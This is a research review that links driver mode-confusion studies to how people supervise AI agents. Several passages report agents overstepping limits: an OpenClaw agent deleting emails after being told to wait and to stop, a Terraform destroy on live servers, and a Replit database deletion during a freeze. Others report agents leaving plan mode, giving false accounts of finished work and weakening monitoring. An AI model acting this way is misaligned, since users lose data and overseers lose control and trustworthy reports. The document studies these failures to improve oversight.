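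The survey had 1,080 respondents, all with experience of Level 2 and most of them in Britain. Each saw one display and said who was controlling the speed, who was steering, and whether they had to keep their hands on the wheel most of the time. After removing outliers, the researchers analysed answers from 1,025 respondents.

The pictures for speed and steering made no detectable difference. Whichever pictures people saw, about 16 per cent thought the car was doing all the steering and more than 18 per cent thought the driver was. For speed, over 30 per cent thought the car had full control and about 8 per cent thought the driver did. The researchers take this spread as a sign of confusion. Some of it surely is, but the question also caused some of it. The possible answers included "partly" the car, "partly" the driver and both "jointly", and someone who understood Level 2 could have picked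 any of these for steering. For speed, full control by the car is arguably the right answer.

The question about hands did have a right answer, and the display affected how many people gave it. With no reminder, 82.5 per cent said they had to hold the wheel. This rose to 87.8 per cent with an icon of hands on a wheel, and to about 94 per cent with an icon and the words "Keep hands on steering wheel". Even the lowest figure probably overstates people's understanding, because the survey's introduction had given everyone the answer a few minutes earlier.

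A plain sentence about the driver's duty therefore worked, while none of the eight drawings of the car's state did. This is useful to designers, but the participants were studying a still picture at a computer. A message that stays on the dashboard for an hour may become as easy to ignore as a caps lock light. As a side effect, the sentence led more people to think the driver was doing all the steering.

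### Confusion or misuse

On 7 May 2016, near Williston in Florida, a Tesla Model S hit the trailer of a lorry that was turning across its path, and the Tesla's driver died. The NTSB, which also investigated Asiana 214, found from the car's records that Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, was on. The driver had used it for 37 minutes of the trip, during which the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds. He did not brake. In its 2017 report, the board blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. The board also thought the car driver had not understood the system's limits.

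We cannot tell from the records what the driver believed. He had switched Autopilot on himself, so he very probably knew which mode the car was in. He may have thought it would stop for a lorry crossing the road, which would be mode confusion. He may equally have known that it might not stop and taken the chance, or he may have stopped paying attention. The log would show the same 25 seconds of hands on the wheel in each case. That figure may be too low, because the car sensed force on the wheel and could miss a hand resting lightly.

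This difficulty is central to Plum and Shi's argument about research on drivers. In their example, a driver in a hands-on Level 2 car picks up a phone to answer a text from a spouse. The driver may believe the car is in Level 3, where texting would be acceptable, or may know it is in Level 2 and answer anyway. Researchers usually call the second case misuse. Good behaviour is just as ambiguous, because a confused driver may watch the road by chance or because the car's design prompts it.

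| | Driver watches the road | Driver texts |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows the car is in Level 2** | Understanding | Misuse |
| **Believes it is in Level 3** | Luck, or a prompt from the car | Mode error |

Plum and Shi point out that each path has its own probability. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 10 of 100 drivers are confused about the mode. Six of them text, and so do 18 of the 90 who know the mode. An observer who treats texting as a sign of confusion will count 24 confused drivers, but only 6 of those are confused. The observer will also miss the 4 confused drivers who don't text.

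In one study, Wilson and colleagues found both drivers who had lost track of the mode and drivers who tricked the sensor in the steering wheel. Someone who tricks the sensor must know that the car requires hands on the wheel.

Behaviour that grows with experience looks more like misuse or complacency than mode confusion, since drivers should learn over time which mode they are in. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Ian Reagan and colleagues at the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) had ten volunteers drive a Volvo with a Level 2 system for a month. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that by the end they were more than twice as likely to handle electronics or take their hands off the wheel as at the start. But drivers might also come to believe, wrongly, that the car can cope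 with anything, and they would take their hands off the wheel in that case too.

Drivers can misunderstand what a car's modes do, or they can be wrong about which mode is active. Van der Ploeg and colleagues trace this distinction to Andrew Monk, who reduced typists' mode errors by adding sounds to keystrokes. Wilson's drivers could have described Level 2 correctly and still been wrong in thinking it was on. If the Florida driver was confused, it was probably about what Autopilot could do. Some researchers use "mode confusion" only for mistakes about which mode is active, which makes studies hard to compare. The remedies also differ, since a brighter icon may help a driver who has lost track of the mode but can do little for one who doesn't understand the mode it indicates.

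Kurpiers, Biebl and colleagues (2020), in *Mode Awareness and Automated Driving*, propose measuring mode awareness through both knowledge and behaviour. A questionnaire tests what drivers know about the systems. During the drive, researchers compare how much attention each driver pays to the road in manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3, and check whether the driver copes when the Level 2 system reaches a limit. A driver who understands the modes should watch the road in Level 2 much as in manual driving, but may look away in Level 3. A driver who fails the questions and looks away in Level 2 is probably confused about what the system does.

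The combination is less conclusive when a driver passes the questionnaire but still looks away. The driver could be misusing the automation, or could understand both levels but be mistaken about which one is active. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to ask which level is active at that moment, and the question would prompt the driver to check the dashboard. The method also takes a lot of time for each participant. Still, it rules out more explanations than either half does alone, and researchers have not yet agreed on a standard to use instead. *Systematic Literature Review on Mode Awareness Definitions and Measures in Automated Driving* (Plum and Shi, 2026) reviews the definitions and measures in use.

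### Owners instead of crews

Some drivers do not know which systems their cars have. *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,487 Americans whose cars, from model year 2021 or later, came with adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance as standard. Of these owners, 17.1 per cent said they had no adaptive cruise control and 29.4 per cent said they had no lane-keeping assistance. Owners were slightly more confident in their answers about lane-keeping, even though they got those wrong more often.

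The researchers checked the answers against a catalogue of models, not the cars themselves, so a few of these owners may have been right. But every car on the list had both systems, so anyone who guessed "yes" counted as correct. Owners who were both right and confident had usually used the system, and many had heard about it from the dealer. Dealers tend to explain these systems briefly, if at all. An owner who has never knowingly used lane-keeping will not expect the wheel to move.

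A driver also has no colleague whose job is to cross-check the mode. Cross-checking can fail, as it did when three pilots missed the autothrottle's change to HOLD. But in the Tesla study, the researchers in the car often pointed out the driver's mistake, as a co-pilot would. A driver alone would not have found out until the car drifted or failed to brake.

Finally, the manufacturer can change the car after selling it. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and carried out the recall through a software update. An airline would brief its crews on a change to the autopilot's warnings before they next flew, but a car owner may just get a note on the screen. An owner who once understood a mode correctly can then end up with a false belief about it.

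## Users who misread what their AI agents were doing

A carmaker might change a car's automation a few times a year, but the harness around an AI agent can change the agent's context mid-task. In February 2026, such a change apparently led an agent to clear hundreds of emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab.

### The emptied inbox

Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through a messaging app. Hers ran on a Mac mini, and she messaged it from her phone. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, so she gave it access to her real one. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about what happened next, including her order to the agent. She told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, but added, "don't action until I tell you to".

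Yue's screenshot shows the agent posting its commands as it ran them. A comment in one command described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. Over the next three minutes she told the agent not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capitals, but it kept running commands. She ran to the Mac mini and shut down all the agent's processes there. Gizmodo reported that she had lost her entire inbox, but the agent later wrote that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, in a message quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

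Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which replaces older messages with a summary, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. According to a version of OpenClaw's documentation page *Compaction* from after the incident, recent messages stay intact and the full conversation remains on disk, but the model receives only a summary of the older part. An instruction given at the start of a long job is therefore among the first things to be summarised.

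Compaction happens silently by default. A user can turn on a notice or type a command that displays the number of compactions so far, but neither shows what the summary left out. Yue believed that the agent still had to wait for her approval, as it had for weeks. If her explanation is right, the model was by then working from a summary that omitted that instruction. She could see the agent's actions on her screen, but not that the instruction was missing.

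Yue's account is first-hand and the mechanism is real, but she did not consider the case fully solved. Someone suggested that other standing instructions might have told the agent to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed one, and added, "that's the part I haven't figured out yet". The compaction summary would settle the question, but none of these accounts quotes it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes the compaction explanation to Yue, while The Daily Star states it as fact.

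The agent's own account suggests that it still had the instruction when it acted. Yue asked it afterwards whether it remembered her telling it not to act without approval, and it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This is weak evidence because her question put the instruction back into the model's input, so the model could have given the same reply even if the instruction had been lost earlier. Loss of the instruction is the more likely explanation, but the agent may have disobeyed an instruction it still had.

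Yue may also have been wrong about what would happen when she typed "stop". Version 2026.2.24, a test version from the same week, added to the list of phrases that halt the agent (OpenClaw, 2026). The new phrases include "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", both of which Yue had typed, though the release notes do not mention her. A phrase on the list works only when it is the whole message. Before the change, her messages probably reached the agent as ordinary conversation rather than as commands to the harness, a difference that a chat window does not show.

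### The wrong servers

Alexey Grigorev, a data scientist who runs the online learning community DataTalks.Club, lost a database in a different way. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he describes setting up a second website on a new laptop with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. To save money, he wanted the new site to share part of the old one's network. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that builds and removes them from a written description and records what it has built in a state file.

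Because of a small mistake in setting up the laptop, the automation misidentified which servers were live, as Fortune (2026) explains. Once Claude Code had the state file, it ran Terraform's "destroy" command to start clean, according to Tom's Hardware. The file also covered the live DataTalks.Club site, so the command erased both sites, including two and a half years of records and the snapshots Grigorev had counted on as backups. Amazon support helped restore the data within about a day.

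Grigorev expected the agent to clean up duplicates, but it was deleting the real resources. Terraform's "destroy" command removes whatever the state file lists, so the file acts much like a mode, and he was wrong about what it covered. He teaches Terraform, so ignorance of the tool doesn't explain the error. A simple on-screen indicator wouldn't have helped either, because the agent was acting on the same mistaken assumption.

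### Permission modes in current products

Users should find it much easier to tell which permission mode is active. Claude Code names the current mode in a status bar, according to Anthropic's documentation.

| Label in the status bar | What the agent does without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual mode on | Reads and searches files |
| Accept edits on | Also creates and edits files in the working folder, and moves, copies or deletes them with common commands |
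| Plan mode on | Investigates and draws up a plan for the user to approve |
| Auto mode on | Takes most actions, after a separate classifier has checked the riskier ones |
| Bypass permissions on | Acts without permission checks |

A user changes mode by pressing Shift and Tab, which steps through manual, accept edits, plan, and then any optional modes the user has enabled. Anthropic notes that if both bypass and auto mode are enabled, the user passes through bypass on the way to auto. A user who stops one press early leaves the agent with no checks when they meant it to have a classifier. The label would show the mistake if the user looked at it.

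Some of the names are also easy to misread. "Accept edits" covers deleting files as well as editing them. The settings file calls manual mode "default", but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that sessions on most paid plans now start in auto mode. Plan mode has the same label however the session began, but it treats certain protected files differently. Anthropic explains that the harness can approve changes to those files by itself in plan mode if the user started the session in a way that makes bypass mode available.

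The label also leaves out part of the permission state. Users can write standing rules that allow particular commands, or click "don't ask again" when the agent requests one. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands, and many of these rules in practice allowed any command. A developer who has forgotten an old rule can see "manual mode on" and wrongly expect the agent to ask before running the next command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, in which the agent doesn't ask for permission.

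Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. The low rejection rate for permission requests could mean that people approve them without reading them, or that most of them are harmless.

The model can also start a mode change. Anthropic says that switches into and out of plan mode are on a fixed list of actions that skip the classifier. A *Bug Report* about GitHub Copilot's command-line agent describes a user who switched to plan mode and asked where to look for a logging problem. The agent found a bug, left plan mode without saying so and changed production code. If the report is accurate, this is mode confusion after an uncommanded mode change, like those pilots reported.

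In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, users chose a mode such as Agent, Plan or Ask from a menu by the chat box. Cursor also added a written reminder of the mode to the model's input, and this reminder could differ from the menu. A forum post, *Mode dropdown shows Agent but assistant is stuck in Plan/Ask mode*, describes an assistant that kept refusing to edit files because plan mode was active, although the menu showed Agent. The user had read the menu correctly, but the agent did not behave as the menu indicated.

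Another Cursor user complained of the opposite problem in *PLAN mode is utterly broken and should be removed (another new problem)*. The menu and the reminder both showed that the agent was in plan mode, and the user knew it was, but the agent still tried to delete lines from a deployed file. It failed only because the command needed an administrator's password. The agent was disobeying, and a clearer label would not have prevented that. Each of the three complaints comes from a single user, and such products change so often that the faults may not have lasted long.

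### Changes without a label

An agent's memory, goal and underlying model can also change what it does next, usually with no label at all.

The underlying model is the easiest of these to display, because the harness itself switches models. OpenClaw can switch to a fallback model when the main one is unavailable, so a user may be supervising a different model from the one they chose. It can also use a fallback to write the compaction summary, without saving that choice in the session's state.

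An agent's memory is harder to show users. The harness can report that it has compacted a conversation, and could even display the summary, but a user would have to read the summary closely to notice that one sentence was missing. The agent's goal is even harder to show, because the harness may have no separate record of it.

Users can also mistake a written instruction for a setting that the software enforces. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a company founder's live database. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the agent's later message that it had done so "without permission during an active code and action freeze". Engineers use "freeze" for a period in which nobody may change the code. The word sounds like a lock, but whatever the freeze consisted of, it did not stop the harness from running the command.

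Yue's order to wait for approval was also text in the conversation. If she had been able to make the harness require approval for every deletion, that setting would have survived compaction because it would not have depended on the conversation. OpenClaw can also save notes to disk before it compacts, but her agent wrote the approval rule into its long-term memory only after the incident, and the rule was still an instruction for the model to follow rather than a setting the harness enforced.

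People supervising an agent can also lose a safeguard they assume is working. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring.

### Opacity or disobedience

These cases are few, and somebody chose to publicise each of them. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. Using a language model, they identified 4,367 posts (about 2.7 per cent) in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not expect. These posts described 6,623 separate failures, which they sorted into 23 categories.

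They did not set out to measure state opacity, but their categories can be regrouped by how they bear on it.

| What went wrong | Categories in the study | Share of failures | State opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gave a false account of its work, its surroundings or its tools | Execution, environment and tooling misrepresentation | 16.5% | Often |
| It broke an instruction, plan, role or security control | Instruction violation, execution deviation, role boundary violation, security circumvention | 26.7% | Mostly disobedience |
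| It went beyond the task or did not ask first | Unsanctioned scope expansion, under-escalation, unsanctioned delegation | 12.3% | Could be either |
| It ran on without progress or stopped early | Unbounded or idle execution, premature termination | 19.9% | Only if the user could not tell |
| It showed poor judgement, wasted resources, flattered the user or leaked data | The other 11 categories | 24.6% | Rarely |

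The boundaries are blurred because a post describes what the user saw, and several causes may fit that description. "Instruction violation", the second-largest category at 13 per cent, would include both an agent that ignored an instruction it had received and one whose harness had dropped the instruction from a summary, as Yue believed hers had. Similarly, an agent that edits files without asking may be overstepping its permissions or using permissions that its user forgot granting.

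Wang and colleagues studied 695 publicly documented incidents. At first they had a separate group for users who could not tell what an agent could access or do. They later merged it into "boundary violation", because in both kinds of case the agent had gone beyond what its user understood they had delegated. The merged category is a reasonable description of the user's experience, but it is less useful to a designer, who might fix opacity with a better display but needs an enforced limit to stop an agent from disobeying.

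The Reddit study has no category for mode confusion. The researchers instructed their classifier that the subject of a failure "is always the agent, not the user". If a developer forgot they had switched on "accept edits" and complained that the agent had stopped asking, the data could record the agent as having wrongly failed to ask. If the developer realized the mistake and blamed themselves, the case would not appear in the data at all. The study therefore cannot show how common mode confusion is, even among people who post on Reddit.

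### False reports

False reports about the agent's own work are the most common of the failures that mislead users, at 10.3 per cent of the total. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise. The agent had written a function there, but nothing called it. Mittal and colleagues had a language model write a scenario based on such posts. In it, an agent says it has created one file and updated three others. The new file is empty and the other three are unchanged, but the agent keeps insisting that the edits went through.

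Agents also misstated what they could do. One said it could not send email, although it was connected to the user's Gmail account. People in the follow-up study rated this category of error among the least serious, but a user who believed the agent would not expect it to send email.

An interface can remain transparent even when the agent's report is false. Coding agents usually leave a diff, a line-by-line record of what changed, and a developer who reads it can discover that the report is wrong. One participant in the follow-up study had made a habit of reading the diff "rather than trusting the agent's summary of what it changed". A false report is dangerous mainly because it is much easier to read than the diff. Outside coding, there may be no convenient record, and the user may have only the agent's report to rely on.

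### Failures that people do not notice

For the follow-up study, 73 experienced users of AI agents read short scenarios illustrating the failures. Each person rated five categories for how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 categories, people tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of -0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. They rated getting around security controls as the most serious failure. Acting without permission and falsely reporting work as finished were also among the failures they rated both serious and hard to notice.

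These ratings are participants' opinions about how easy the failures are to notice, and nobody tested whether they could spot them. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category. The two ratings may also be linked, since a failure can seem worse because it is hard to catch.

People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. Experience may teach users what to look for, but the experienced group also included only people who had noticed the failure, because anyone who missed it would have reported never experiencing it. The survey of pilots' automation surprises had the same weakness.

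Users also recall failures poorly. When Mittal and colleagues asked the participants to recall a failure before showing them any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 described a specific one. Their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. No one mentioned excessive flattery and apology, yet 13 of the 16 people who later rated that category had experienced it.

The Reddit posts are good evidence that these kinds of failure exist, but they are no better for judging how common each one is. A category's rank among the posts had almost no relationship to the share of participants who had experienced it. People post about what is unusual or infuriating, and most of the failures came from communities devoted to coding tools. The classifier also missed roughly a third of the failures that the researchers had found in 95 posts labelled by hand, though about 95 per cent of the failures it reported were real.

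When asked what they would do differently in the long run, participants most often proposed changing the agent's instructions (36 per cent of suggestions). This is sensible if the original instruction was vague, but it does not help a user whose instruction was clear and then disappeared.

### Students surprised by an agent

In a small Virginia Tech study, *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) observed 20 computer science undergraduates using an AI agent, OpenClaw, for five everyday tasks with invented documents and a test email account. The students used it to find a payment deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan two days of work and check an assignment before submission. All of them had used chatbots, but few had much experience with agents. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several scales and wrote down what had seemed most confusing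 or risky.

The email caused the most trouble. OpenClaw sent it without showing the student a draft first, and all 20 students mentioned this. They rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at 4.65 on average, against 2.85 or less for every other job. Most still thought the email itself was adequate or good. The researchers call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that the user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent did it without explicit authorisation.

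Pochampally and colleagues argue that this differs from the automation surprises that Sarter and Woods documented among pilots. A surprised pilot does not understand what the automation did or why, while these students understood that the agent had sent an email, and some had told it to. One student acknowledged this but still thought that a safeguard should have stopped the agent from sending the email before a person had reviewed it.

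The distinction is sound, but the study cannot fully separate the two. One student might have wrongly expected the agent to ask, which is a false belief about its permissions, while another might have had no expectation and disliked the result afterwards. To tell them apart, the researchers would have had to ask each student beforehand what the agent would do next, as Sarter and Woods did with pilots in the simulator.

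The surprise was clearer in the planning job, where OpenClaw gave the students a schedule and also saved it as a file. Eight of the 20 remarked on the unexpected file, and one complained that the agent had created it "and failed to mention" it. The schedule was useful and the file did no harm, but the students had thought they were just getting an answer when the agent was also changing a folder's contents.

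The students' ratings barely reflected this. On one scale, students rated how well they had understood, before the agent acted, what it would do. The planning job averaged 3.75, the second-highest of the five, even though what the agent did had surprised two in five students.

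## An experiment on people checking a coding agent

The Virginia Tech researchers had little to compare the students' ratings with except the students' own comments. In a stronger test, researchers hide a known fault in the agent's work and compare what people say about their checking with whether they find the fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 36 people and a coding agent.

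They began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI, both students and working professionals, about times when they had accepted its output without looking closely. Often this was a choice. People checked less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had done well so far. But some had not noticed they had stopped checking until something went wrong. One realised only after finding that the AI had cited an article that did not exist.

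People could also keep busy without evaluating anything. One described long exchanges with an AI in which the user's side was mostly "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this". An onlooker might well take that person for an attentive supervisor. For the experiment, the researchers therefore separated three kinds of oversight:

- Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met every requirement, and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions.
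- Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do to check, such as reading the code, going back to the requirements, running examples or questioning the agent.
- Effective oversight is whether they find the fault and fix it.

### Six small programming tasks

The participants were aged 19 to 35 and knew at least basic Python. Each did six short tasks in two rounds of three. For each task, they read a brief and asked the agent to write one function, which it put straight into the file. They could then read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in, and the researchers had told them that these covered only basic functionality.

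In each round, the agent produced correct code once, a silent defect once and a visible failure once. Code with a silent defect broke one of the requirements but passed the checks. Code with a visible failure did not pass, and a comment pointed out the problem. The order varied between participants. Before starting the second round, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. The researchers logged every prompt, edit and test run, and recorded keystrokes and cursor movements. They also tracked gaze with smart glasses and took heart and breathing measurements with a watch.

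People readily noticed the visible failures, which is unsurprising because they could not hand in the code until it passed. They fixed the silent defects in only 28 of 71 attempts (39 per cent). With so few attempts, the underlying rate for these tasks could plausibly be between about 29 and 51 per cent.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room bookings | Merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
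| Attendance lists | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Machine status | Keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Members' bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The success rate ranged from 8 to 75 per cent across the six defects, while average confidence varied by less than one point. The overall rate of 39 per cent therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

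More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7 per cent, intermediate programmers 39.1 per cent and advanced programmers 57.1 per cent. The correlation was modest (0.34, p = 0.041), and there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, who fixed two defects in 12 attempts. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Dissanayake and colleagues report that the less skilled programmers were not correspondingly less confident.

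People also did better in the second round, fixing 51 per cent of the silent defects compared with 28 per cent in the first. They were no more likely to check something, but their checks more often led them to recognise the defect. They may have improved partly because they had just seen their results. One participant, who had failed a task without realising it, began to suspect "a trap in the questions". Users of real agents seldom get such a warning, so the first-round figure may be closer to ordinary use. But another participant put in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes, and people may check real work more carefully.

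A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 attempts when it came immediately after the failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

### From a passing check to acceptance

The billing task shows how someone can check the code and still accept a defect. The function was supposed to work out each member's total from a list of charges, refunds and cancellations. If a member paid £40 for a class and received a full refund, the total should be zero, but the agent's code ignores the refund and returns £40.

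A participant asks for the function and runs the automatic checks, which pass. They then rerun the example from the brief, which also looks right, and ask the agent to check its work. None of these steps necessarily involves a refund. A more careful participant might sensibly try a cancelled charge, but the code handles cancellations correctly, so the result only adds to their confidence. The defect shows up if the participant enters a charge and an equal refund, or reads the few lines that deal with refunds. Otherwise, the participant accepts the code. One participant said of the example tests and the automatic checks, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

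The researchers traced all 71 attempts in this way.

| How the attempt ended | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a real risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced a result that revealed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
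| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Few people skipped checking altogether. Most of those who failed had run checks that would not reliably reveal the defect. In five attempts, the evidence was on the screen but the participant misread it, much as the Boeing 747 pilots sometimes looked at a mode label without working out what it meant.

### What people said about their own checking

Participants left 43 silent defects unfixed, and in 34 of those cases (79 per cent) they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, confidence averaged 4.12 after a failure and 4.30 after a success. In the second round, the averages were 3.94 and 4.22. Seeing their first results did not make people's confidence significantly more accurate.

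Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 when people fixed the defect and 3.49 when they did not. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect but not the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed (p = 0.014). The ratings were less useful for comparing people, because someone who generally gave high ratings did not necessarily check more than someone who gave low ones.

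Even this result may make the rating look more reliable than it is. People gave it after the task, when those who had found a defect had good reason to feel thorough. They had also spent longer, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for the others, but some of that time must have gone on the repair. Their ratings may therefore reflect finding the defect as much as checking carefully.

The main lesson for subjective tests is that people who miss a fault may still report that they checked well. A developer could not tell from an average confidence rating above 4 on a questionnaire whether test users had caught most of the faults or hardly any. Asking the same people to rate two interfaces might work better, since changes in a person's thoroughness ratings were somewhat informative, but this experiment had only one interface.

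The sensors could not replace a known fault as a test of how well people checked the agent. Differences in eye movements between successful and unsuccessful attempts mostly disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared each person's success with their own failure. The watch measurements did not distinguish successful attempts from unsuccessful ones either. The clearest sign of success in the keyboard and cursor data was inactivity. People went without typing for 62 per cent of the time when they fixed the defect and 43 per cent when they did not, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

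The experiment measures missed faults in finished work, not false beliefs about an agent's state. The agent always edited the file directly, and nobody asked participants what it was doing or what it was allowed to do. Someone who handed in the faulty billing code was wrong about the code and, loosely, about whether the work was finished, but not about the agent's permissions or current goal. An excellent code reviewer could still be surprised when an agent sends an email without asking. People are probably also overconfident about an agent's state, but this study cannot show that.

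### What people think an agent has done

A few experiments come closer, by scoring what people believe an agent did during a task. The best of them is *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which 20 people who used AI agents at least weekly watched replays of an agent doing office jobs such as screening job applicants or sorting customer reviews. In every replay, either the agent made an error or its prompt contained one. In one, the agent was supposed to add only new reviews to a spreadsheet but added all of them.

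Sometimes participants had only a chat window with a progress checklist. At other times they also had a graph of the agent's steps and could click on each step to see its input and output. Afterwards they judged whether the job had succeeded, described what the agent had done and rated their own understanding.

| Measure | Chat only | Chat and graph |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the process answered correctly | 57% | 82% |
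| Main steps recalled | 78% | 94% |
| Correctly judged whether the job had succeeded | 7 of 23 | 15 of 23 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 5) | 3.88 | 4.47 |

This is fairly good news for subjective tests, because people did have a better understanding of the interface they said they understood better. But their ratings were a poor guide to how well they understood either one. With chat alone, they rated their understanding at nearly 4 out of 5 but got more than two-fifths of the questions wrong. The judgements of success should also be interpreted with some care, because every job contained an error. Anyone who distrusted everything would have judged every job correctly, and the graph may have made people more suspicious as well as better informed.

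Ratings can also mislead. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three small studies of people checking a browser agent called Magentic-UI, with 12 participants in each. The last tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but were barely more accurate (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display that the agent was right (0.85). A developer who relied on those confidence ratings would have judged the display a clear improvement. Twelve people are too few to estimate any of these effects precisely.

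One of their earlier studies, which compared three ways of summarising the agent's work, seems at odds with the result for Wu's graph. A flowchart of the agent's steps did worst. People recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers with the flowchart and 65 per cent with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so the gap may not be due to the designs alone. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A graph may help people find out what an agent did while also making a bad result seem credible.

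In the first of the three studies, a participant formed a false belief about the state of a shopping cart after reading the agent's log. The participant had asked the agent to order a pizza with garlic puffs and fries. The log showed three items in the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two.

Programmers can be similarly wrong about code they have just asked an agent to write. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) had 14 programmers add features to a website for managing academic conferences. One task was to restrict who could see the details of each submitted paper. Afterwards, the programmers described the rules the code enforced without looking at it, and the researchers compared each rule with what the code did. One participant wrote that "unrelated users can see nothing", although any user could open the paper itself.

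When the programmers had used Claude Code, 12.1 per cent of the rules they described were wrong, compared with 4.7 per cent when they had used Aporia, a tool that asks yes-or-no questions about the design and keeps a list of the answers. Seven participants who had worked with Claude Code began to voice doubts only when they had to describe what they had built. A questionnaire with only a rating scale would not have prompted those doubts, so it may help to have people explain the system before they rate how well they understand it.

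### What an agent is doing or may do

Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment in which they stopped a language-model agent mid-task, asked its supervisor what it was doing or could do without permission, and scored the answer. They have instead asked people to rate their own awareness. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, gave 16 developers a dashboard for supervising several coding agents at once. The developers' measured rate of task completion was 63 per cent higher with the dashboard, and they rated their own awareness of what the agents were doing as better.

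The closest experiment on permissions scored people's decisions rather than their beliefs. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action, and another decided only on those that a model referred to them. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

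The group that set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than the group that decided everything (95 per cent interval 8.1 to 32.1). They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but usually said yes when the assistant asked. Yet the three groups' ratings of their control and understanding did not differ reliably.

Yan cannot say why the rule-setters approved more. They may have mistakenly felt that their rules had already dealt with the risk, or they may have been happy for the assistant to buy the lounge pass. To find out, Yan would have had to ask them, before each action, whether the assistant could go ahead by itself.

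## How far the cockpit and driving findings apply to AI agents

Predictions about mode confusion in people who supervise agents will rest largely on research with pilots and drivers until researchers directly test what supervisors believe about an agent's state. Applying that research to agents involves three claims: that people supervising agents make the same error, that the error has the same causes, and that the same remedies work. One can be true without the others. For example, a user might have a false belief about an agent for a reason that pilots never encounter, and a setting that blocks deletion would protect that user whatever the reason.

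### Cockpit, car and agent

A pilot can read the autopilot's mode from lamps on the control panel and from green and white text on the main displays (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008). A driver reads icons, and the user of an AI agent reads mostly prose. The three systems also differ in ways unrelated to their displays.

| | Airliner autopilot | Partly automated car | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of modes | Many, from a fixed list | A few levels, plus standby states | A few permission modes, but no fixed list of goals or instructions |
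| Who changes them | The crew or the autopilot | The driver, the car, or the maker through an update | The user, the harness or the model |
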